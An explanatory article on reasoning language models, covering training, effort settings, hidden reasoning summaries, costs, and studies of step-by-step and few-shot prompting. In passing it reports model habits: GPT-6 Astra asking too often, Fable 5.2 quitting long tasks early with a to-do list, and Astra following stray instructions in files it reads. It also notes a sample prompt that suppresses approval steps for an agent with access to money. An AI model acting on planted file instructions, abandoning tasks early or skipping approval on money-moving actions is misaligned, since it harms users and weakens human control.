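# Prompting, trusting and documenting AI models that reason at length

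## What is a reasoning model, and what can its user see and set?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. A conventional chat model, the kind most people first met in ChatGPT in late 2022, uses this process to begin its answer at once. A reasoning model uses the same process but writes its chain of thought first, which can go on for pages and which the user usually can't read.

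OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. As of the end of 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes Claude, are all reasoning models, and on several of them the user can no longer switch the reasoning off. Much of the common advice about chatbots (which phrases to add to a request, how to interpret a confident tone) predates reasoning models and needs to be rechecked.

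### From request to answer

A chat model that answers 47 × 86 with only a number has to produce the first digits before it has written down any intermediate products. The amount of computation for each token is roughly fixed, so a harder sum gets no extra time, and if the first digits are wrong, later digits can't correct them. A reasoning model can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and add the two to get 4,042. It can then check the result another way (50 × 86 is 4,300, less 258, which is 4,042 again) before it starts the reply. The notes work as scratch paper because every token written feeds into the computation of the next one. A chat model can do some of this too if it sets out the steps in its visible answer, and a strong current model would probably get 47 × 86 right with no notes at all. The difference shows on problems that need hundreds of such steps, with wrong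 turns along the way.

A request begins with the prompt, which contains the user's text, any standing instructions from whoever built the application, and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model then writes reasoning tokens, which OpenAI estimates can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. It may also call a tool by writing a request to search the web or run code, for example. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reasons about that result and may call another tool. The visible answer comes last, though some models also write short progress notes along the way.

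The tool step is newer than the rest. When o1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison went through its documentation and described its limits in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The first version did not support tools, images or standing instructions, and users waited between a few seconds and several minutes for a response. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) presented o1's successors, o3 and o4-mini, as models that combine reasoning with tool use. Claude models now think between tool calls without special configuration. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 models can continue reasoning, or answer an independent part of the request, while a slow tool is still running.

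Two things can go wrong in this sequence that have no counterpart in a chat model. One is that the model runs out of room. Reasoning tokens count towards the limit on a response's length, so a request with a tight limit can end in the middle of the notes, before a single word of the answer, and OpenAI charges for it all the same. The company advises developers to set aside at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. (Willison reported about the same figure for o1 in 2024, so that piece of advice has aged unusually well.)

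The other is that the model loses its earlier reasoning between turns. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 received only the visible conversation when the user wrote again, without their own earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 models keep it by default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that from this version on, the system discards earlier reasoning if the application edits the conversation history, which can make answers worse. Claude Fable 5.2 by default rejects a request that sends back old reasoning when the history before it has been changed. People using Anthropic's own app never run into this, because the app manages the history, but a developer who trims old messages to save money may well.

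### How training produces long reasoning

Reasoning models learn mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests, rather than from chains of thought written by hand. The model makes several attempts at each problem. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed ones less probable. The process repeats over a very large number of problems.

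DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a paper describing its training, made the details public. Its procedure scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly the training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is no push, so the training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

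Responses grow longer during training, even though this formula doesn't reward length, because attempts that break a problem into steps, check a result or abandon a bad approach are right more often. DeepSeek's researchers saw this in a precursor called R1-Zero, which they trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

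OpenAI has disclosed much less about o1. It did report that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each question. The second finding led to the effort settings described below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, still lists reinforcement learning as part of training, alongside pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) and alignment work.

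In the basic form of this method, the reward depends on the final answer, and the notes matter only to the extent that they lead to it. This training therefore puts no direct pressure on the notes to be readable or to give a true account of how the model reached its result.

### What the user can set

The main control is reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think more or less before and while it answers. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" and "minimal" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh" and "max", though few models accept every value. Anthropic's has five levels, from "low" to "max". Effort started as a setting for developers, but the Claude app now has an effort menu next to the send button. Anthropic tells subscribers there that a higher level takes longer and uses up their allowance faster. Some OpenAI models also have a separate "pro" mode, which puts more work into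 each answer at whatever effort level the user has chosen.

The effort setting changes how much a model tends to think but doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens, because current models also use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether and how long to think. According to Anthropic's description from the time of Claude Opus 4.8, the model skips thinking on simple tasks at "low", may skip it on simple queries at "medium", almost always thinks at "high", and always thinks at the two levels above that. One conversation can therefore contain some answers with reasoning and some without.

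Anthropic removed the option to turn thinking off from its Claude Opus models in stages. On Opus 4.6 to 4.8, thinking was off unless the developer asked for it. On Opus 5 it is on unless the developer turns it off, and on Opus 5.5 it is always on. OpenAI made the same change between GPT-6 Sol, which accepts the setting "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have no off switch either, nor do the newest flagships. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The table shows which settings were available in early December 2026, according to the two companies' documentation.

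| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? | Effort level if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | OpenAI advises starting at medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only in part: it can skip the thinking up front and keep the thinking between tool calls | High |
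| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Medium |

"Always on" means that the user can't turn thinking off, but the name is slightly misleading because the model may still answer without thinking. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that models in this group answer easier queries directly. For the cheaper models that keep an off switch, "reasoning model" and "chat model" are two ways of running the same product. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, starts its answer at once when its effort is set to "none", as any chat model does.

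Users can also try to steer the thinking with written instructions, but the advice on how to do this has already become outdated once. Anthropic's page from the Opus 4.8 period recommends adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message to prevent thinking on that turn. This usually works on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that, in the company's own tests, the line no longer stopped Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. It advises developers to delete the line and lower the effort instead. An application that relied on the line to keep responses within a small token limit can now run out of tokens before any answer appears.

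Several older and more exact controls have gone. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Programmers used to set it to zero when they wanted the same answer twice. A related setting, top_p, excludes the least probable tokens. OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 to leave out both settings, along with the option that returned each token's probability, which some applications had used as a rough measure of confidence. For earlier GPT-6 models, the restriction applies only while reasoning is on. Anthropic also tells developers to omit temperature and related settings on Fable 5.2, where some values produce an error.

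Anthropic has also phased out the explicit thinking budget, which let developers cap a Claude model's reasoning at, for instance, 10,000 tokens. It discourages using the budget on the 4.6 models, and later models don't accept it. The remaining hard limit covers the reasoning and the answer together, so using it to restrain the reasoning risks cutting off the answer. Both companies are replacing exact settings with a coarse control and leaving the rest to the model.

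### What the user sees and what the user pays for

The reasoning trace is the full, unedited chain of thought. Most products instead display a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace. The two are easy to confuse because the summary is in the first person and reads like someone thinking aloud. Anthropic states that the text its interface returns as "thinking" is never the raw chain of thought. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic added that one model does the reasoning and another writes the summary. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw tokens either, and sends developers a summary only if they request one.

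OpenAI's documentation gives an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary of the model's reasoning runs to more than seventy, including a plan to keep things brief and a thought about adding a hint of Parisian charm. The example shows that a summary can have little to do with anything difficult, and the reader has no reasoning trace to check it against.

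Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, still returned its full thinking, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who runs it can read every token of its reasoning. A developer who uses Claude or GPT-6.2 may well receive the complete reasoning as an encrypted block to send back with the next message, but can't read it. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer isn't a reliable workaround, because several current Claude models may decline.

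Anthropic and OpenAI charge for all of the hidden reasoning, and they bill it as output, which costs more than input. In one sample bill from Anthropic, 312 of the 348 output tokens went on thinking, so about nine tenths of the output the customer pays for is text they never see. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate the sample response costs about 1.4 cents, and a response that used all 25,000 tokens of OpenAI's suggested allowance would cost $1. A service that handled a million requests like the sample each day would pay about $14,000 a day. The length of the summary doesn't indicate the cost, because the companies charge for the full reasoning behind it. The usage figures that come with each response include the number of reasoning tokens, which is the only exact fact a developer gets about the hidden trace.

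The user of a late-2026 model writes a prompt, chooses a reasoning level, waits, and receives an answer, perhaps with a paraphrase of some of the model's reasoning. Older prompting habits developed with models that didn't reason before answering, and it isn't obvious which of them still help a model that plans and checks its work without being asked. It is also unclear how far to believe the answer, since the system generates both the confidence it expresses and the reasoning it displays. Anyone who deploys such a model, as a product or inside an organisation, has to decide what to tell its users about how often it is wrong.

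## Do "think step by step" and solved examples still help?

The two best-known prompting techniques are older than reasoning models. One adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to a question. The other, few-shot prompting, puts a few solved examples before the question (asking with no examples is zero-shot prompting). In existing tests, adding the sentence slows a reasoning model down and gives almost no benefit. Solved examples have lowered scores on mathematics and science questions but raised them a lot on at least one labelling task. Many published measurements of these techniques also share a flaw that can make a gain look like a loss, as *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) showed.

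### Why they worked on chat models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced what they called chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out by hand, and the model followed the pattern by writing out its working for a new problem before answering. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to make a model do this without examples. Both methods made chat models write out the kind of working that reasoning models now produce by default.

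Neither method worked on every model. Wei's group saw a benefit only in models with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more, and most models under 10 billion did worse with the method. Kojima's group also found larger gains in larger models. Those models are now old, and many newer ones write out their working without being asked, which is what both methods were meant to make models do.

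The techniques haven't lost their value at the same rate in every model family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave 218 Python programming tasks to an older and a newer model from each of three families, using five kinds of prompt. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made its results worse, while Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from solved examples. All six are chat models from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence about how prompting advice ages than about how to prompt current models.

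### "Think step by step" on a model that already does

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested "think step by step" on eight models. They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, which are PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The researchers ran every question 25 times with each prompt.

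Three of the eight were reasoning models. The step-by-step prompt changed their average accuracy by +2.9% (o3-mini), +3.1% (o4-mini) and −3.3% (Gemini Flash 2.5), compared with the direct prompt. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 extra seconds. A user who adds "think step by step" out of habit therefore waits longer for a small change in accuracy, which may be for the worse.

The five chat models gained more, with gains ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Meincke and colleagues also ran the questions with no instruction about how to answer, and found that many recent models already did some step-by-step reasoning. Asking those models for it made little difference. Part of the gain over the direct prompt came from dropping that prompt's instruction to skip the working.

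Most benchmarks ask each question once. With 25 runs per question, the researchers could also count how many questions a model got right every single time, and this strict score can fall while the average rises. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model always gets right, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, and it is right all 25 times on 50% of the questions. Now suppose a step-by-step prompt doubles its success on the hard questions to 40% but brings in an occasional slip, so that each easy question comes out right 98% of the time. The average climbs to 69%. The chance of 25 right answers in a row on an easy question, however, is

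$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

so only about 30 of the 50 easy questions keep their perfect record. The hard ones contribute practically nothing, and the strict score drops from 50% to 30%.

Something like this happened with the real models. Step-by-step prompts generally raised the chat models' averages, but on the stricter measure of getting a question right all 25 times, Gemini Pro 1.5's score fell by 17.2%. Sonnet 3.5 improved on both measures. Among the reasoning models, Gemini Flash 2.5 lost 13.1% on the strict measure, about four times the drop in its average. The average is the relevant score for someone with a single hard question, but the strict score probably matters more to a company that sends thousands of routine requests through the same prompt.

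Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make mistakes, which may explain the slips. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in code generation by making small changes to task descriptions. In one example, irregular capitalisation led a small Qwen model with a step-by-step prompt to use a different algorithm for the same scheduling problem. Across six models, whether step-by-step prompts helped depended on the model family, the task and how explicit the prompt was.

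In a larger and newer comparison, *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, using the same scoring program throughout. They separated the models into two groups. The first group was eight chat models, which only the prompt asked to reason. Five different reasoning prompts raised these models' accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 percentage points over a direct prompt, and the differences among the five were too small to distinguish from chance. An elaborate instruction to gather information, make a plan and carry it out did no better than the plain sentence.

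The second group contained four open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download), two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The direct prompt scored 70.84% and "think step by step" scored 70.69%. None of the five reasoning prompts moved accuracy by more than 0.51 points in either direction, and neither did repeating the question. The only technique with a clear effect was having the model write its own background document and then answer from it, which lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

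Preet and colleagues ran each question once, with temperature at zero, so their study can't detect the kind of unreliability that the Wharton group found. It also didn't cover essays, research or long programming jobs. Together, the two studies tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on multiple-choice questions, and in both, adding "think step by step" made little difference to average scores.

### Solved examples: when do they get in the way?

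The first strong evidence against solved examples came from medicine, from a Microsoft team that had previously done very well with them. The team's Medprompt procedure improved GPT-4's exam answers by looking up solved questions similar to each new one and putting them in the prompt with step-by-step explanations. It then ran the new question several times with the answer options shuffled and took a majority vote. This brought GPT-4 Turbo to 90.2% on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

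Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, then tried o1-preview, the first version of o1, which scored 96.0% with the question alone. When they added five solved examples, accuracy on MedQA fell significantly. On the other medical tests, the effect of examples was inconsistent and, on average, negative. Of the other parts of the old procedure, a more detailed task description helped slightly, and majority voting helped on every test. OpenAI also warned in its guide at the time that too much added context could hurt performance.

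Nori and colleagues suggested that the examples may have confused the model, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. MedQA contains some faulty questions, so a model at 96% has very little room to improve. That would hide a benefit from examples, but it doesn't explain a drop in accuracy.

DeepSeek reported the same thing about its own model two months later. According to Ariel and colleagues' list of published claims, DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting consistently lowered R1's performance and recommended asking without examples. The list also notes that DeepSeek didn't state how it obtained the answers without examples, so the claim is hard to assess, though still plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1's early training included thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. A few more in a prompt would probably add little.

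Solved examples can lower scores even when they include long reasoning. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested this on smaller models that had learned from R1's reasoning traces. Each example was relevant to the problem and included long reasoning in R1's style, so it looked more like what such a model writes than a short question and answer does. Compared with asking the question alone, adding these examples considerably lowered scores on GPQA Diamond and on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

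Examples can also help a reasoning model a great deal. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the full R1 model on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. The model was right 76.77% of the time with no examples and 91.29% with 30. The examples probably helped because they contained information the question didn't. A model that reasons well enough can solve a competition problem from the text alone, but the boundary between "positive" and "very positive" in a particular dataset is a convention that it can't work out by reasoning. So the common advice that examples harm reasoning models seems to me too broad, though it may well be right for self-contained problems.

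Examples affect format as well as reasoning, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers with the question alone, with "Let's think step by step", and with the best-scoring number of worked examples. The examples came either from the dataset or from correct solutions the model itself had written after a step-by-step prompt.

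| Model | Question alone | Step-by-step sentence | Examples from the dataset | The model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost ten points when it had to follow other people's worked solutions, but not when it followed its own. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to distraction, because the model has to imitate an unfamiliar style and layout while it solves the problem. Qwen lost only one point. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but the paper's table has the 87.6% shown here.) Llama, the weakest of the three, gained 13 points from the examples, though the single sentence helped it slightly more.

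The effect of format is clearest when the same solutions are scored in two ways. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation, and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final number. With 16 examples the first score rose to 81.1%, mostly because Qwen picked up the notation rather than because its arithmetic improved.

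Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar problem in widely used scoring programs, which marked down correct answers when the prompt had no examples. Once they corrected the scoring, the stronger open models did about as well or better without examples. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most cases, so these models can't have been learning much mathematics from them. Older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B still did better with examples after the correction.

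Neither study shows much about frontier models. Pushkin's paper appeared in August 2026, but its three models date from 2024, have 7 to 8 billion parameters and lack a separate reasoning phase. It used a single benchmark and randomly chosen examples. Its result for Mathstral is consistent with the results for o1-preview and R1, but it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2 would respond to a well-chosen example.

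### What counts as a direct answer?

All these gains and losses are differences between accuracy with a technique and accuracy without it, the baseline. For step-by-step reasoning, the baseline is hard to obtain because it requires answers produced without any such reasoning. Researchers usually ask the model for the answer alone, but Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons did anything to make sure it complied.

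They compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give its final answer without any working, but didn't restrict its output. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for working. They ran both baselines and a step-by-step prompt on 29 open-weight models with any reasoning mode turned off.

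The models often did not follow the request. On GSM8K, 43% of answers to prompts with this request ran past 16 tokens, and the share for individual models ranged from none to all. Even when the prompt forbade any working under any circumstances, models answered at length a third of the time on the mathematics tests. A language model judge, checked against human raters, found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and in at most 1% of the short ones.

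This matters because the baseline then contains some of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. It is like a drug trial in which part of the placebo group has been taking the drug. Call accuracy with step-by-step reasoning $C$, accuracy with forced answers $F$ and accuracy with requested answers $R$, and let $w$ be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short answers as accurate as forced ones, then

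$$R \approx wC + (1-w)F$$

and subtracting both sides from $C$ gives

$$C - R \approx (1-w)(C - F)$$

So the gain over requested answers is only a fraction $1-w$ of the gain over forced ones.

For Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off, the measured gain from step-by-step prompting depended heavily on the baseline. On 398 competition mathematics problems, the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points. Because 79% of the model's requested answers were long, the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Reasoning helps this model a lot, but the gain over requested answers is small because the model was already reasoning in most of them.

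The formula's assumptions hold only roughly. Across the 29 models, long requested answers to the competition problems were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for step-by-step answers and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. Some long answers merely restate the question. On a fourth benchmark, where the correct answers are often long names, length is a poor indicator of reasoning and the correction didn't help. Forcing an answer can also disturb a model in other ways, so accuracy on forced answers isn't a pure measure of reasoning.

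An independent study, *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also found that models often keep reasoning when they are not supposed to. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed visible reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended mathematics questions. Telling five models to answer directly without any reasoning raised the share of bare answers to such questions from almost nothing to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Under that instruction, 62% of open-ended responses still contained reasoning, compared with only 5% of multiple-choice ones. The chat-model gains in the Wharton report and *ReasonLab* are therefore probably less distorted than gains on open-ended mathematics would be, because both used multiple-choice questions.

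The baseline also affected whether solved examples appeared to help. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions in the prompt, each followed by its answer without any working. These examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average when measured with requested answers, but raised it by 2.87 points when measured with forced answers.

The models copied the format of the five bare answers and almost stopped writing out their working, so the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested comparison, this loss of reasoning outweighed any benefit from the examples. In the forced comparison, the models could not reason with or without the examples, so the examples' small benefit became visible. Both figures are correct, but the one from the requested comparison shows what happens when such examples go into an ordinary prompt for a chat model. It is not evidence that the examples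 made the questions harder to understand.

It remains unclear why examples hurt o1-preview. The medical examples in that test also seem to have shown answers without working, but this may not explain the result, because a prompt full of short answers doesn't switch off the model's hidden reasoning. Nori's team also reports that o1-preview used more tokens with examples than with a detailed task description, although the examples themselves may account for some of the increase.

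Which baseline to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to add a sentence to a prompt should compare it with the prompt they would otherwise send, and let the model reason as it normally would. The Wharton figures for o3-mini and o4-mini are valid for that purpose. They don't measure how much reasoning helps those models, because both kept reasoning out of sight when the prompt told them not to think. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because they can depend on the baseline. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, the model that gained more from step-by-step prompting changed in about one pair in five.

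### Tests on the newest models

Very few controlled studies have tested either technique on current frontier models. *ReasonLab* included GPT-5.4 and several Claude and Gemini models, but Preet and colleagues used only the direct prompt on all the reasoning models they reached through a company's service, because they couldn't keep the service's settings the same across techniques. Lei's team tried a step-by-step prompt on GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode off, and Ariel's team ran Qwen4-Max the same way. None of these studies tested either technique on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with reasoning on.

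The gap probably matters little for "think step by step". In 2025 the phrase had already stopped helping reasoning models much weaker than today's, and it seems unlikely to start helping models that reason more. The effect of solved examples is less certain. Newer models need them even less on self-contained problems, but nobody has shown whether the examples still do harm or whether the newest models simply ignore them. Examples that convey a convention, as with the Amazon reviews, will probably keep helping, because better reasoning can't supply the missing information.

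## How should a prompt for a reasoning model be written?

A prompt for a current reasoning model should state the goal, any context the model wouldn't otherwise have, the limits it must work within, what counts as a finished job and what form the answer should take. It should usually leave the method to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic agree on this. They disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier guides, about solved examples, asking a model to check its work and how hard to push it to act. Almost all of this advice rests on tests that the companies haven't published.

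### From short prompts to outcomes

OpenAI's guide for o1 and o3, from early 2025, told developers to keep prompts short and direct and to leave out "think step by step". In passages Willison quoted in *OpenAI reasoning models*, the guide also told them to try a prompt without examples first and add a few only if the output needed them. Any examples had to match the instructions closely, because a mismatch could produce poor results. The guide also advised including only the most relevant documents and being very specific about the end goal.

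Willison doubted two of these points. He considered examples the most powerful prompting technique he knew, and he preferred to put a lot of material in the prompt and let the model work out what mattered. He also found that these models avoided Markdown (simple markup for headings and lists) unless the instructions began with "Formatting re-enabled". An OpenAI employee told him that this was a temporary measure. Prompts tend to collect lines like this, and a year later people often forget why they were added.

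By April 2026, when Willison (2026) noted the release of OpenAI's tips for GPT-5.5, the emphasis had moved from keeping prompts short to specifying outcomes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model decide how to reach it. In its main example, a customer service prompt, the recommended version asks the model to resolve the customer's issue. It defines success as deciding eligibility from the policy and account data, completing any permitted action before replying, and asking for the smallest missing piece of information if evidence is lacking. The discouraged version tells the model to inspect A, then B, compare every field, think through all possible exceptions, pick a tool, call it and explain the entire process.

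OpenAI explains that older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track. GPT-5.5 follows instructions literally and thoroughly, so it will carry out a pointless procedure in full. If a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the delivery record may be enough to answer them, and a rule to compare every field of the order first only delays the answer.

The GPT-5.5 guide also recommends stopping conditions, which a chat model without tools hardly needed. A model that can search the web has to decide when it has searched enough. One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells the model to start with one broad search and allows another if, for example, a required fact is missing or the user asked for a complete list. It rules out searching again just to improve the wording.

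OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* keeps the outcome-first approach and adds a policy on what the model may do without asking, because GPT-5.6 can be proactive and persistent. The model should report without making changes when asked to explain or review something. If asked to fix something, it may make local changes and run harmless tests, but it must get confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions or changing outside systems.

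GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI's GPT-6 guide supplies text that tells it to infer what the user wants, favour action and prepare a result for review before asking for approval. Other samples encourage it to hand parts of a job to subagents (further copies of a model that work in parallel) and discourage it from writing tests for trivial code changes. Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in files it reads as it works, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files for stray guidance.

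Much of the newest advice therefore corrects the habits of one particular model. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, sometimes ends a long task early with a list of what remains, mostly at low and medium effort, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* offers a paragraph to prevent this. Such corrections stop applying when the model is replaced. A team that kept its GPT-5.6 permission policy and pasted the GPT-6 text below it would be telling the model both to hold back and to press on.

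Some of the samples also need careful review before use. One of OpenAI's GPT-6 samples tells the model not to add warnings or approval steps for hypothetical risks. That may suit a programmer working on a private copy of the code, but I wouldn't give it to an agent with access to customers' money. For agents that handle payments or customer records, Anthropic recommends telling the model to prepare a payment and leave its release to a person. It adds that this text guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, so a person should still approve every call to a tool that can move money.

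OpenAI's guide for the general public is simpler. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, it describes four optional parts of a prompt: goal, context, output format and boundaries. A short request often doesn't need to state any of them. For larger jobs, the guide suggests one or two firm limits, such as keeping the approved dates and budget figures unchanged.

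### What did the tests of shorter prompts measure?

The OpenAI guide for GPT-5.6 gives figures to support its advice to remove repeated instructions and examples and to simplify the descriptions of tools. It reports that leaner system prompts, the standing instructions an application sends before the user's message, raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal test runs with coding agents. They also reduced total tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%.

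The guide doesn't give the number of runs, the tasks, or the length of the prompts before and after. It also doesn't specify whether the gain is relative, which would raise a score of 60 to between 66 and 69, or in percentage points, which would raise it to between 70 and 75. The effect of deleting instructions isn't separated from that of simplifying tool descriptions. The gain must also depend on how bloated the original prompts were. OpenAI calls the ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks.

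The savings are easier to explain than the higher scores. A coding agent may call the model dozens of times in one job, and each call includes the system prompt. Over 50 calls, a 10,000-token prompt adds up to 500,000 input tokens, so halving it saves 250,000. A discount for repeated text reduces the saving in money. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question would save almost nothing.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut with a more modest result. The company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable loss on its coding tests. This suggests that most of the old text no longer helped, but not that removing it improved the answers. Both companies tested programming, where a program can often check the result,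 so their figures are little help in deciding how long a prompt for tutoring or legal drafting should be.

The Product Compass, a newsletter by a heavy user, argues instead that Opus 5 needs more instructions. Its author wrote a new rule each time a failure recurred and, after two weeks, still had eight blocks of rules worth keeping. The first told the model to go ahead with quick, reversible work instead of asking permission. This is one person's experience, but it conflicts with the companies' advice less than it seems to. OpenAI also says to keep style guidance and examples that correct a measured gap, and rules that each stop a known failure are very different from unneeded text that makes up 80% of a prompt.

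Independent research only partly supports the companies' advice. The controlled tests of "think step by step" support dropping that phrase, but they didn't compare an outcome-first prompt with a detailed procedure for the same job. That comparison would be cheap to run, and it's a pity that the companies haven't published one.

### Steps, examples and self-checks in Anthropic's guides

Anthropic also prefers general instructions to prescribed steps. Its general guide says that "think thoroughly" often leads Claude to reason better than a plan written by hand does. The guide still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. A procedure that a regulator requires should be in the prompt, however well the model reasons.

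Anthropic gave similar advice in 2025, when its *Extended thinking tips* told developers to begin with general instructions, read Claude's thinking and then add specific instructions to steer it. The second step has since become harder to follow, because Claude 5 and later models return no thinking text by default and only a summary on request, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers therefore have less information for finding where the reasoning went wrong than they had in early 2025.

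Anthropic is more positive about examples than OpenAI was for its o-series models. It calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and reports that worked examples shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking. Each worked example should give the problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. But the Claude Code team found that examples of how to use a tool restrict the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It prefers to design tools with self-explanatory options, such as a to-do list with the statuses "pending", "in progress" and "completed".

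I don't think these findings conflict. An example can supply a convention that the model can't work out, as with the Amazon reviews. But an example of a search query shows only one way to search, and a capable model may find a better one.

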